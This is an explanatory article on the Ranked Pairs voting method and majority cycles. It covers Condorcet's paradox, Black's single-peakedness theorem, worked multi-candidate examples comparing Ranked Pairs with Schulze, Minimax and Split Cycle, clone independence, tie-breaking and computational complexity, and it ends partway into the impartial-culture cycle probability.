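# Ranked Pairs and majority cycles: how often elections have no head-to-head winner, and whether it matters

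## How majorities can run in a circle

Ranked Pairs is a method for electing one person from ballots on which voters rank the candidates. The economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed it in 1987. It is one of several voting rules that compare the candidates two at a time, as in a round-robin tournament, and elect the candidate who wins every comparison. These rules are named after the Marquis de Condorcet (1743–94), a French mathematician and political philosopher, who also discovered their main difficulty. With three or more candidates, it is possible that no candidate wins every comparison, because one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. Political scientists have argued for decades about how often this happens in practice and how much it matters.

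### Three voters

Three voters and three candidates are enough to produce the circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* uses these rankings:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 rank A above B, so A beats B by 2 to 1. Voters 1 and 2 rank B above C, so B beats C by 2 to 1. Voters 2 and 3 rank C above A, so C beats A by 2 to 1. Whichever candidate takes office, two of the three voters would have preferred the same rival.

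Each of these voters has a consistent ranking, and the circle appears only when the rankings are added up. Felsenthal (2010) traces the paradox to the fact that the majorities consist of different people. No voter can belong to all three, because that would require ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, which no ranking allows. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, objects to the singular phrase "cyclical majority" because a cycle always involves at least three majorities, with no member common to them all.

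A *pairwise majority* is the result of counting how many ballots rank each of two candidates above the other. A *Condorcet winner* is a candidate who beats every other candidate in pairwise comparison. The three-voter election has none, and its circle is called a *majority cycle*, or the Condorcet paradox. A *Condorcet method* is a voting rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one.

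All Condorcet methods therefore agree in any election with a Condorcet winner. They differ in their *completion rule*, which picks a winner when there is no Condorcet winner. One old proposal uses the Borda count, which awards candidates points for their place on each ballot. Ranked Pairs lets stronger majorities override weaker ones.

Many completion rules choose only from the *Smith set*, the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate is the set's only member. If there is no Condorcet winner and no two candidates have tied, the set has at least three members, and, as Miller points out, they can all be arranged in a single circle in which each beats the next.

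### Top cycles, lower cycles and ties

An election can contain a cycle and still have a Condorcet winner. Miller shows this by adding a fourth candidate, D, to the three-voter example. Suppose everyone ranks D second, so that the rankings become ADBC, BDCA and CDAB. D now beats A, B and C by 2 to 1 each, and is the Condorcet winner despite being nobody's first choice. A, B and C still beat one another in a circle, but this affects only who comes second.

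If each voter now moves D down one place, the rankings become ABDC, BCDA and CADB, and D loses every comparison by 2 to 1. The circle among A, B and C is unchanged, but the election no longer has a Condorcet winner, and the Smith set is A, B and C. The circle is now a *top cycle*, meaning a majority cycle that leaves the election without a Condorcet winner. Every cycle is a top cycle when there are only three candidates, but with four or more, the share of elections that contain any cycle can be larger than the share that contain a top cycle, and the two figures are easy to confuse.

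An *exact tie* can also leave an election without a Condorcet winner, even when there is no circle. Suppose two voters rank the candidates ABC and BAC. A and B both beat C, but they tie with each other at one vote each. One more ballot that ranks one of them above the other would break the tie.

The common name "circular tie" invites confusion here, because a majority cycle need not involve any equal totals. Condorcet's own first example, from his *Essai* of 1785, has none. Barnett, in *The French Connection* (2020), an article for the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), translates the passage, in which Condorcet supposes 60 voters. Their ballots work out as follows:

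| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 23 | A, B, C |
| 17 | B, C, A |
| 2 | B, A, C |
| 10 | C, A, B |
| 8 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. These are clear results. To reverse even the closest one, four of the voters who prefer A to B would have to change their minds. B would then beat both rivals, which would break the circle.

In the three-voter example, the majorities are exactly tied in strength, since each is 2 to 1. A, B and C are in symmetrical positions, so no rule that treats all voters and all candidates alike can choose one of them without drawing lots. Condorcet's 60-voter example gives a rule more information, because some majorities are larger than others.

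### Which defeat is the narrowest?

Condorcet meant to use those differences in his general rule of 1785, which was to take the propositions that have a majority one after another, "beginning with those which have the largest" (Barnett's translation), and to disregard the weaker ones once the stronger have produced a result. Among the 60 voters, "B is better than C" has 42 votes and "C is better than A" has 35, which together give the order B, C, A. Condorcet would set aside "A is better than B", which has 33 votes, because it contradicts that order.

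Condorcet was much less clear about larger numbers of candidates. In another passage of the *Essai*, he proposes deleting the least supported propositions from a contradictory set, but he gives no example. The nineteenth-century mathematician Isaac Todhunter complained that Condorcet's "obscurity and self-contradiction are without any parallel", and scholars still offer competing reconstructions of his method.

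For the simpler case of three candidates, Condorcet proposed electing the one whose defeat is the narrowest. He did so in *On the Constitution and the Functions of Provincial Assemblies*, an essay that scholars date to 1788 or 1789. A lost to C by 10 votes, B lost to A by 6, and C lost to B by 24, so B wins. Most later Condorcet methods, including Ranked Pairs, elect the same candidate as this rule when three candidates form a cycle and every voter has ranked all of them.

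That last condition matters because "narrowest" can mean more than one thing. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze 2018), which presents a rival Condorcet method, lists several ways to measure the strength of a majority. The two that matter most in practice are the *margin*, which is the winner's votes minus the loser's in a pairwise comparison, and *winning votes*, which are the winner's votes alone.

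If every ballot ranks every candidate, the choice between them makes no difference. With *n* voters and *w* winning votes, the loser has *n* − *w* votes and the margin is 2*w* − *n*, which rises and falls with *w*. But many real elections let voters leave candidates unranked, and a voter who ranks neither of two candidates adds nothing to either side of that comparison. Take 100 voters, of whom 48 rank only A, 32 rank B, C, A, and 20 rank C, A, B:

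| Pairwise majority | Votes | Margin | Winning votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 68 to 32 | 36 | 68 |
| B over C | 32 to 20 | 12 | 32 |
| C over A | 52 to 48 | 4 | 52 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so the majorities run in a circle. By margin, A's loss to C is the weakest of the three defeats, so A wins. By winning votes, the weakest is C's loss to B, because only 32 people ranked B above C, so C wins. The same ballots produce different winners depending on how one treats the 48 voters who ranked only A and so expressed no preference between B and C.

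Either reading can be defended. Schulze starts from the idea that a good method overrules as few voters as possible. Counted literally, setting aside B's victory over C overrules 32 people, while setting aside C's victory over A overrules 52, which favours winning votes. A defender of margins can reply that 48 people preferred A to C, so C's majority over A is only four.

### Preferences that fit a line

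Condorcet's work on voting attracted few followers at first. The political scientist Iain McLean, quoted in the MAA article, counted four separate discoveries of voting theory, three of which later generations forgot. The lasting revival began in the mid-twentieth century with Duncan Black, who trained and taught at the University of Glasgow, and the American economist Kenneth Arrow.

Black (1948) asked when a committee could be sure of avoiding a cycle. He supposed that the motions or candidates lie along a line, such as a political spectrum from left to right. Each member has a favourite point on the line and, of two candidates on the same side of that point, prefers the nearer one. If the candidates are on opposite sides, the member may prefer either. These rankings are called *single-peaked* because a graph of how much the member likes each candidate rises to one peak and then falls.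 Black proved that if all preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, there is always a Condorcet winner.

The argument is short. Suppose there are 101 voters.

1. Line the voters up from left to right according to the position of their favourite candidate. Voters with the same favourite can stand in any order. The 51st is the median voter, with 50 people on either side. Call the median voter's favourite M.
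2. Pick any candidate to the left of M, and call that candidate L. The median voter prefers M to L, since M is the median voter's favourite.
3. The 50 voters to the right of the median have their favourites at M or further right. For each of them, M is either the favourite or lies between the favourite and L. They all prefer M to L too.
4. That makes at least 51 votes out of 101, so M beats L. Exchanging left and right in the argument shows that M also beats every candidate to the right. M is the Condorcet winner.

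The same reasoning rules out cycles among the other candidates. Without M, the rankings still fit the line, so one of the remaining candidates must beat all the others. Repeating this puts every candidate in order.

The number of voters must be odd only to prevent ties. With an even number, the two middle voters may have different favourites, and those favourites may tie. Miller notes that at least one candidate is still unbeaten in that case.

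The theorem does not apply to the three-voter example because A, B and C are each some voter's last choice. When three candidates stand on a line, no voter with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last, so none of the three can be in the middle.

According to Aldrich, in *Duncan Black*, Black believed the result could grow into a general theory of politics, comparable to what Adam Smith had done for markets. But it is a strong assumption that all positions fit on a single line. If voters care about two separate issues, say taxes and immigration, and candidates can combine positions on them freely, majorities can still form a cycle even when each voter's preferences are single-peaked in a natural extended sense.

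On the other hand, Black's condition is sufficient and not necessary. Plenty of electorates fit no line and have a Condorcet winner all the same. Condorcet's *Essai* supplies a case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, with 81 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | A, B, C |
| 1 | A, C, B |
| 29 | B, A, C |
| 10 | B, C, A |
| 10 | C, A, B |
| 1 | C, B, A |

All six possible rankings occur, so every candidate is some voter's last choice, and the candidates can't be arranged on a line that fits every voter's ranking. A still beats both rivals head-to-head, B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21.

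For three candidates, Miller derives an exact test for a cycle by cancelling opposite rankings. A voter who ranks the candidates ABC and a voter who ranks them CBA disagree on every pair, so removing both changes no margin. Once all such opposite pairs are removed, at most three of the six possible rankings remain. A cycle exists if and only if the remaining rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, or their three opposites, and each accounts for less than half of the remaining ballots.

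Condorcet's 60 voters reduce to 15 with ABC, 17 with BCA and 8 with CAB. These are the rankings of the three-voter example, and none is held by half of the remaining 40 voters, so there is a cycle. The 81 voters reduce to 29 with ABC, 9 with BCA and 19 with BAC, a mixture that cannot produce a cycle. A modest number of ballots in the circular pattern therefore does not create a cycle if the rest of the electorate clearly leans one way. A cycle requires a fairly even split among particular rankings, which most distributions of voters do not produce.

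Some kinds of decision produce cycles readily, though. Miller's example is the division of a fixed sum, where every voter wants a larger share. Three voters with ten units to divide might start with shares of 3, 3 and 4. A proposal of 4, 4 and 2 wins the votes of the first two. A proposal of 2, 5 and 3 then beats that one with the votes of the second and third. The original division beats this last proposal with the votes of the first and third, completing the cycle. Whenever one division beats another, somebody can design a third that completes a cycle. Nothing like a left-right line prevents this, because each voter's ideal is to take everything.

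Arrow showed in 1951 that the problem extends beyond pairwise majorities. Under any rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates, some set of ballots either produces an inconsistent collective ranking or violates one of a few modest fairness conditions. His theorem assumes that voters may rank the candidates in any order. Black's result drops that assumption, so the two are compatible.

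### Instant-runoff voting

Few public elections use a Condorcet method, and most of the real ranked ballots that researchers have searched for cycles come from elections that use *instant-runoff voting*, usually called ranked choice voting in the United States. Each ballot first counts for its top choice. Unless somebody already holds a majority, the count drops whoever is in last place and transfers each of those ballots to its next remaining choice. This repeats until one candidate has a majority of the ballots that still rank a remaining candidate.

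This procedure can eliminate a Condorcet winner. In another 60-voter example from Condorcet's *Essai*, also translated in the MAA article, C beats A by 37 to 23 and B by 41 to 19. The first choices are again 23 for A, 19 for B and 18 for C. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, would elect A. An instant runoff would eliminate C first, and 16 of C's 18 ballots would then pass to B, who would defeat A by 35 to 25. A Condorcet method would elect C.

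But the rankings remain on the ballots after C is eliminated. Where election officials publish the complete ballot records, anyone can count all the pairwise majorities, including those that played no part in the official result.

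## A four-candidate example: how Ranked Pairs chooses a winner

Condorcet's rule for three candidates elects the one with the narrowest defeat. With four or more candidates, several circles can overlap, and a candidate can have more than one defeat. Ranked Pairs deals with this by going through the majorities in order of strength:

1. Compare every pair of candidates, and note the winner and the margin.
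2. Sort these majorities from strongest to weakest.
3. Start at the top of the list and *lock* each majority in turn, which means that its winner must finish above its loser. If a majority would close a circle with those already locked, skip it.
4. Read off the ranking. The candidate at the top wins.

Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, described the same procedure as a process of elimination. It starts with every possible ranking of the candidates and removes those that contradict the strongest majority, then those that contradict the next strongest, and so on, ignoring any majority that would remove all the remaining rankings. Locking gives the same result with less writing, because four candidates have 24 possible rankings and ten have more than 3.6 million.

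### Twenty-one ballots

Suppose 21 voters rank four candidates as follows:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 8 | A, C, D, B |
| 2 | B, A, D, C |
| 4 | C, D, B, A |
| 4 | D, B, A, C |
| 3 | D, C, B, A |

Every candidate loses to somebody. A loses to B and D, B loses to C and D, C loses to A, and D loses to C. The Smith set therefore contains all four. Sorted by margin, the majorities are:

| Majority | Votes | Margin | Step |
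|---|---|---|---|
| D over B | 19 to 2 | 17 | Lock |
| C over B | 15 to 6 | 9 | Lock |
| A over C | 14 to 7 | 7 | Lock |
| B over A | 13 to 8 | 5 | Skip |
| C over D | 12 to 9 | 3 | Lock |
| D over A | 11 to 10 | 1 | Skip |

The first three majorities put A above C, C above B, and D above B, and they do not conflict. The fourth, B over A, would create a cycle (A over C, C over B, B over A), so Ranked Pairs skips it. The fifth, C over D, conflicts with none of the first three and places D below both C and A. The last, D over A, contradicts that order, so Ranked Pairs skips it too. The final ranking is A, C, D, B, and A wins.

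A wins despite losing two of its three head-to-head comparisons. The defence is that each skipped majority conflicts with a chain of larger ones. For example, honouring the 13 to 8 vote for B over A would mean setting aside either the 14 to 7 vote for A over C or the 15 to 6 vote for C over B.

### Why the count always ends in a ranking

If no two candidates tie and no two majorities are equally strong, the locked majorities give a single ranking of all the candidates. They can't form a circle, because the count skips any majority that would complete one. They also order every pair of candidates, either through the locked majority between the two or, if the count skipped that majority, through a chain of locked majorities that already ranked them the other way.

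In the finished ranking, each candidate beats the one directly below. The count skips a majority for Y over X only when the majorities already locked in form a chain from X down to Y. That chain must pass through at least one other candidate, who then ranks between X and Y, so X and Y are never adjacent. In the ranking A, C, D, B, A beats C, C beats D, and D beats B.

A Condorcet winner always comes first. A circle that included this candidate would need a majority against them, and there is none, so the count locks all of their victories.

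The same argument applies to the Smith set. Nobody outside the set beats anyone inside it, so no circle can include both members and outsiders. Ranked Pairs therefore locks every member's victory over an outsider, and all the members finish above all the outsiders. Outsiders also can't affect the order of the members, because any circle that affects that order lies entirely within the set. If 15 candidates run and three form the Smith set, we can find the winner by counting only those three.

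### Other winners from the same ballots

*Minimax*, the most direct extension of Condorcet's three-candidate rule, elects the candidate whose worst defeat is the narrowest. In the 21-ballot election, A's worst defeat is by 5 votes, B's by 17, C's by 7 and D's by 3, so D wins.

The Schulze method, also known as beatpath, compares chains of head-to-head victories leading from one candidate to another. A chain's strength is the smallest margin in it. X finishes above Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain from Y to X. D reaches A through B, by margins of 17 and 5, so this chain has a strength of 5. A reaches D through C, by margins of 7 and 3, for a strength of 3. D finishes above A and everyone else, because it has a chain of strength at least 5 to each of them, while no chain to D can be stronger than 3, the margin of its only defeat, to C. The full ranking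 is D, A, C, B.

Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Split Cycle*, propose a more cautious rule. It finds every circle, marks the narrowest victory in each, and then discards all the marked victories at once. Any candidate with no remaining defeat is a potential winner. The 21 ballots contain three circles:

| Circle | Margins | Narrowest victory |
|---|---|---|
| A over C, C over B, B over A | 7, 9, 5 | B over A |
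| A over C, C over D, D over A | 7, 3, 1 | D over A |
| A over C, C over D, D over B, B over A | 7, 3, 17, 5 | C over D |

After the discards, C and D still defeat B, and A still defeats C. A and D are therefore undefeated under Split Cycle, and a further rule, such as a runoff or a lottery, has to choose between them. Holliday and Pacuit prove that the winners under Ranked Pairs and Schulze are always among Split Cycle's undefeated candidates.

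Whether A or D has the better claim to win depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule only has to pick a winner, D is favoured, because electing D means setting aside one defeat, by 3, while electing A means setting aside two, by 5 and 1. If it has to rank all four candidates, the closest comparison is between the rankings A, C, D, B and D, A, C, B. Both contradict B's victory over A. The first also contradicts D's victory over A, by 1, and the second also contradicts C's victory over D, by 3, so this comparison favours A.

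This disagreement cannot arise among three candidates when all the strengths differ. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, with the last victory the weakest. Ranked Pairs locks in the first two victories and skips the third, so X wins. Each candidate has exactly one defeat, and X's is the narrowest, so Minimax also elects X. Schulze elects X too, because every chain from another candidate to X ends with Z's weak victory, while X's chains to Y and Z use only the two stronger victories. Split Cycle discards Z's victory, so only X is undefeated.

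Ranked Pairs and Schulze still agree when more than three candidates run, as long as only three are in the Smith set, because candidates outside the set can't affect the winner under either rule. But Minimax can elect a candidate from outside the set, which is partly why Ranked Pairs exists.

### Clones

Tideman's interest in voting rules goes back to a school election. At 12, he ran for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle, and he also nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

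Suppose that all of Michelle's voters had Charlotte as their second choice, and all of Charlotte's had Michelle. Then 23 of the 36 voters preferred both girls to Tideman, and he won only because those voters split their votes between the two. Tideman calls candidates like Michelle and Charlotte *clones*. Two or more candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them or level with any of them. A rule is *independent of clones* if adding or removing a clone never changes whether one of the clones wins or, if none of them does, which other candidate wins. The change may affect which clone wins.

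Nominating clones hurts a party under plurality voting but helps it under the Borda count. If a party nominates a second candidate whom everyone ranks immediately below its first, the first candidate gains a point on every ballot, while a rival gains a point only on ballots that rank the rival above both.

Tideman checked 13 existing rules and found only two that were independent of clones. One was instant-runoff voting, which can eliminate a Condorcet winner. The other, Thomas Schwartz's GOCHA rule, declares a tie whenever there is a top cycle. Minimax passed when clones came in pairs but failed when there were three. His counterexample has 27 voters. Fifteen of them rank W, X and Y above Z, and the other twelve rank Z first:

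| Majority | Margin |
|---|---|
| X over Y | 13 |
| W over X | 9 |
| Y over W | 5 |
| W over Z, X over Z, Y over Z | 3 each |

W, X and Y are clones, and each of them beats Z. They also form a cycle in which W beats X, X beats Y and Y beats W, all by larger margins than their victories over Z. Z therefore has the narrowest worst defeat and wins under Minimax, despite losing every comparison. If W withdraws, X beats both remaining candidates and wins, so under Minimax the majority group loses the office because it ran a third candidate. Ranked Pairs locks X over Y and W over X, skips Y over W because it would complete the cycle, and then locks the three victories over Z. W wins, and if W withdraws, X wins, so the office stays with the same group.

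Applying Minimax only to candidates in the top cycle would exclude Z here, but Tideman shows that clones can still change the result. In his next example, three clones beat one another in a cycle by 11, 9 and 7 votes, and each beats an outsider, Y, by 3. Y beats Z by 5, and Z beats each clone by 1. All five candidates are in the top cycle, so the restriction excludes no one. Minimax elects Y, whose worst defeat is by 3, but if one clone withdraws, another wins. The large margins among the clones should not affect a contest between the clones and anyone else.

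No voter ranks an outsider between clones, so every clone has the same margin against a given outsider. Ranked Pairs either locks all of these majorities or skips them all, and the majorities among the clones only decide their order within the group.

It is unclear how much this protection matters in practice. Tideman thought that the situations in which Minimax fails were extremely improbable, and suggested that "all but the most sophisticated electorates" might prefer Minimax because it is simpler. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, adds that perfect clones are unlikely in political elections with many voters, because two candidates are no longer clones if even one voter ranks a third candidate between them. The theorem therefore shows that a party does not lose by nominating perfect clones, but it does not guarantee the same for candidates who are merely similar.

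### Comparing two rankings

You can test a proposed Ranked Pairs ranking without repeating the count by comparing it with a rival ranking. Whichever of the two contradicts the strongest majority on which they disagree cannot be the Ranked Pairs ranking.

For example, A, C, D, B and D, A, C, B disagree on two majorities, C over D by 3 and D over A by 1. The second ranking contradicts the stronger one, so it is wrong. The same test can be done with two lists. For each ranking, write down the margin of every candidate over every candidate placed lower, with a minus sign for defeats, and sort the numbers:

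| Ranking | Margins, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| A, C, D, B | 17, 9, 7, 3, −1, −5 |
| D, A, C, B | 17, 9, 7, 1, −3, −5 |

The lists first differ in the fourth place, where 3 is greater than 1.

The test works because Ranked Pairs contradicts a majority only when stronger locked majorities force it to. Suppose the correct ranking contradicted the strongest majority on which the two rankings disagree. The rankings agree on all stronger majorities, so the rival ranking also respects the locked ones that forced the contradiction. The rival would then have to contradict the same majority, and the two rankings would not disagree about it.

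This comparison also explains why Ranked Pairs is *monotone*, meaning that a winner cannot lose because some voters move that candidate up their ballots. If A is the winner and rises on some ballots, A's victories grow and A's defeats shrink or turn into victories. The original ranking puts A first, so it agrees with all of A's victories. When it is compared with any other ranking, the majorities on its side are at least as large as before, and those on the other side are no larger. The original ranking therefore still wins every comparison, so the entire ranking stays the same. Instant-runoff voting is not monotone, because extra support for one candidate can change the order of eliminations.

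Removing the top candidate also leaves the order of the others unchanged. The top candidate wins every locked majority they are part of, so no chain of locked majorities between two other candidates passes through them. If A withdraws from the 21-ballot election, the others still finish in the order C, D, B. The runner-up is therefore the candidate who would have won if the winner had not run. Removing the last candidate also leaves the order of the others unchanged.

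Removing a candidate from the middle, however, can change the order of the others. If C withdraws instead, D beats both A and B, and B beats A. The order becomes D, B, A, so A drops from first place to last.

### A family of rules

Aazami and Bray (2025), in *p-Orderings*, show how Ranked Pairs relates to two other well-known rules. For any ranking, take the margins of all the majorities that it contradicts, raise each to some power *p*, and add them up. The best ranking is the one with the smallest total:

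total = *m*₁^*p* + *m*₂^*p* + … + *m*ₖ^*p*

When *p* is close to zero, every term is close to 1, so the total is close to the number of contradicted majorities. Minimizing that number is the *Slater rule*. When *p* is 1, the total is the sum of the margins, and minimizing it is the *Kemeny-Young rule*. According to Tideman, H. Peyton Young worked through Condorcet's obscure argument and concluded that Condorcet intended this rule for larger numbers of candidates. As *p* grows, the largest contradicted margin increasingly dominates the total. Aazami and Bray prove that beyond some value of *p*, which depends on the election, the best ranking is always the Ranked Pairs ranking.

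The 21 ballots separate the first rule from the other two:

| Ranking | Contradicted margins | Number (Slater) | Sum (Kemeny-Young) | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, D, B, A | 7 | 1 | 7 | 49 |
| A, C, D, B | 5, 1 | 2 | 6 | 26 |
| D, A, C, B | 5, 3 | 2 | 8 | 34 |

The Slater rule elects C, whose ranking contradicts only one majority. The other two rules elect A, and the winner changes from C to A at an exponent of about 0.76. D doesn't win at any exponent, because the best ranking with D on top contradicts margins of 5 and 3, and that total is always larger than the total for 5 and 1.

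The proof works because, if all the margins are different whole numbers, raising them to a large enough power makes each term greater than all the smaller terms combined. With margins of 11, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, Aazami and Bray find that an exponent of 9 is enough for the 11 to outweigh the other five together. When the exponent is large enough, no number of smaller majorities can compensate for contradicting a larger one, which is the priority the locking procedure enforces.

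They also give a reason for using powers. Only powers of the margin, multiplied by a constant, meet three conditions: the score for a contradicted margin varies continuously with its size, never falls as the margin grows, and gives the same ranking if every voter casts ten identical ballots instead of one. This does not establish which power is best. The Kemeny-Young rule gives some weight to the number of smaller majorities, which many people would find reasonable, but it is not independent of clones.

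### The case for Ranked Pairs over Schulze

Charles Munger Jr., a physicist and campaigner for electoral reform in California, argues that Ranked Pairs is the best Condorcet method and that Schulze is its only serious rival. He accepts that top cycles are so rare that any adequate completion rule would do in practice. But a law has to specify one, and he thinks Ranked Pairs is easier to explain and check, and more informative about the losing candidates. He also claims that Ranked Pairs and Schulze are the only Condorcet methods independent of clones.

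That last claim is wrong as it stands. Holliday and Pacuit prove that Split Cycle is independent of clones, and Tideman had already shown the same for Schwartz's GOCHA rule, which also elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. But Split Cycle and GOCHA can leave several candidates tied even when every margin is different, as Split Cycle does with A and D. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that, among the Condorcet methods Holliday and Pacuit compare, only Ranked Pairs and Schulze are independent of clones and always choose a single winner when all margins differ.

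Munger's point about checking is stronger. If officials publish the table of margins, any voter can compare the official ranking with a proposed alternative by writing out two sorted lists. Verifying a Schulze result requires searching for the strongest chain between each pair of candidates, and the number of possible chains grows quickly with the number of candidates. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) supports a related claim. It defines a stricter form of clone independence that concerns the steps of the count as well as its result. Ranked Pairs and instant-runoff voting satisfy it, but Schulze does not. Ranked Pairs proceeds in natural rounds, one majority at a time, while Schulze has no comparable sequence.

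He is also right that the Schulze ranking can change when its top candidate withdraws. If every voter's ranking on the 21 ballots is reversed, the Schulze ranking becomes B, C, A, D. If B then withdraws, C beats A by 7, D beats C by 3, and A beats D by 1. The Schulze method drops the weakest majority, A's over D, so the new ranking is D, C, A, and D moves from last to first. On the same reversed ballots, Ranked Pairs gives B, D, C, A, and removing B leaves D, C, A.

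Even if removing the top candidate leaves the rest of a ranking unchanged, the ranking can still change when another candidate enters or leaves. Holliday and Pacuit call E a *spoiler* for A if A would win without E, more voters prefer A to E than E to A, and neither A nor E wins when E runs. In the 21-ballot election, D would win under Ranked Pairs if C did not run, but C beats D head-to-head, so C is not a spoiler by this definition.

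Their example of a true spoiler has five candidates. The majorities appear below from strongest to weakest, with the steps of the Ranked Pairs count before and after E enters:

| Majority | Without E | With E |
|---|---|---|
| C over E | | Lock |
| E over B | | Lock |
| A over B | Lock | Lock |
| B over C | Lock | Skip |
| C over D | Lock | Lock |
| D over A | Skip | Lock |
| E over D | | Lock |
| A over E | | Skip |
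| D over B | Skip | Lock |
| C over A | Skip | Lock |

Without E, the count locks the chain A, B, C, D, and A wins. E's entry creates a strong new chain from C through E to B, so the count skips B over C. That pair had connected A to D, and without it the count can lock D over A. The final ranking is C, E, D, A, B. C wins instead of A because E entered, even though A beats E head-to-head.

Schulze fails the same test. Split Cycle passes it, and so does Minimax. Holliday and Pacuit's comparison of the four rules includes the following properties:

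| Property | Ranked Pairs | Schulze | Minimax | Split Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner always in the Smith set | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent of clones | Yes, with suitable handling of ties | Yes | No | Yes |
| Monotone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No spoilers of the kind defined above | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| New voters who rank the winner first cannot make that candidate lose | No | No | Yes | Yes |
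| Single winner whenever all margins differ | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Unlike monotonicity, the fifth row concerns additional voters. These voters support their favourite in every comparison, but their lower rankings also change the margins among the other candidates. Under Ranked Pairs and Schulze, those changes can make the favourite lose.

Split Cycle's advantages come partly from leaving more cases undecided. It keeps A among the potential winners when Ranked Pairs would have to choose, and leaves the choice to a runoff or a lottery. Holliday and Pacuit consider this tradeoff acceptable because they think excluding a candidate without justification is worse than a tie. The lack of a decision is a bigger drawback for a public office that needs an immediate winner.

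The Schulze method aims to overrule as few voters as possible. In the 21-ballot election, its winner has a worst defeat of 3, against 5 for the Ranked Pairs winner. Schulze cites random simulations in which his method agreed with Minimax almost 99% of the time, and it avoids Minimax's problem with clones. It is also much more widely used than Ranked Pairs. By October 2026, Schulze had counted over 200 organisations using it, with more than four million members in total, and he believes this exceeds all other Condorcet methods combined. Neither rule has a clear advantage in choosing the winner, so Munger's case rests mainly on transparency and on the meaning of the full ranking.

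### Equal strengths

So far, every majority has had a different margin. If two have the same margin, the order in which the count takes them can change the winner. In the three-voter example from the previous section, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, all by 2 to 1. The count skips whichever majority comes last, so any of the three candidates can win.

Tideman originally handled ties by trying every possible order. Candidates who win under at least one order are tied, and a randomly chosen voter's ballot breaks the tie. He proved that Ranked Pairs is independent of clones when there are no troublesome ties, and he suspected that this solution would preserve the property when there are. He invited readers to find a proof or counterexample.

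In *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, Zavist and Tideman (1989) gave a counterexample with nine voters and seven candidates, two of whom, B and B′, are clones. Every margin is either 3 or 1. Some ways of ordering the pairs with equal margins make A the winner, but none does once B′ is removed, so the clone's presence changes an unrelated candidate's chances.

Their remedy uses one voter's ballot to settle the order before the count begins:

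1. Draw a ballot. If it ranks any candidates as equal, separate them at random.
2. If two candidates are exactly tied, treat the one who is higher on the drawn ballot as the winner of that comparison.
3. For majorities of equal strength, write each pair with the higher candidate on the drawn ballot first. Take the pairs in the order of their first candidates, and pairs with the same first candidate in the order of their second.

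If the drawn ballot is A, B, C, the count considers the pairs in the order AB, AC, BC. In the three-voter election, it locks A over B, then C over A, and skips B over C. C wins, although C is last on the drawn ballot. The ballot only sets the order of the comparisons and does not count as an extra vote for its favourite. Of the other two ballots, one would make A the winner and the other B, so the three candidates have equal chances.

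This procedure is independent of clones because clones are adjacent on every ballot, including the drawn one, so the order of comparisons never puts an outsider between them. However, the result can depend on whose ballot is drawn. Holliday and Pacuit report that Tideman suggested avoiding this by running the count once for each voter's ballot and declaring a tie among all the candidates who win at least once. That version treats voters equally and is still independent of clones. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) studies a stricter requirement, under which, if a group of clones wins, the winner must be the member the rule would choose from that group alone. Most of the familiar clone-proof rules fail this requirement, but a variant of Ranked Pairs meets it.

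The version that accepts every possible order can also be hard to compute. In the nine-voter counterexample, ten majorities have a margin of 3 and eleven have a margin of 1, so there are 10! × 11! possible orders, or about 145 trillion. Some shortcuts are possible, but in 2012 Markus Brill and Felix Fischer proved that deciding whether a given candidate can win under some order is *NP-complete*. This means that a proposed order is easy to check, but no algorithm can find a winning one quickly in every case unless P = NP, which would make many other hard problems easy too. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) shows that the problem is NP-complete even with eight voters, if the number of candidates can grow without limit.

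Another result by Zavist and Tideman makes it easy to verify that a ranking can come out of the count. A ranking can result from some order of the majorities if, whenever it places X above Y, a chain of victories leads down the ranking from X to Y, and each victory is at least as strong as any majority for Y over X. A computer can check this for each pair without trying any order of the majorities.

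Not all rules of this type have this difficulty. River is a close relative of Ranked Pairs, and *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method* (Döring, Malanowski and Neubert, 2025) gives a fast algorithm that finds all of River's winners under every possible order.

A single Ranked Pairs count with a fixed order is also fast. *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (2025) classifies it as *P-complete*, so the running time grows only moderately with the number of candidates, but splitting the work among many processors is unlikely to speed it up much. For a public election with a handful of candidates, a computer can usually run either version very quickly. Equal margins are rare when there are many voters, as *The River Method* (2025) notes, so the tie-breaking procedure matters mostly to committees and small clubs.

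## Random ballots and simulated electorates

The choice of completion rule affects the winner only in elections that have no Condorcet winner. The simplest way to estimate how often this happens is to assume, without using election data, that each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Researchers call this model *impartial culture*. Its best-known result is that, with three candidates and a large electorate, majorities form a cycle 8.77% of the time.

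### Where 8.77% comes from

Three candidates have six possible rankings, so three voters can fill in their ballots in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. A cycle requires the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, or their opposites CBA, ACB and BAC. The voters can divide either set among themselves in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, produce a cycle.

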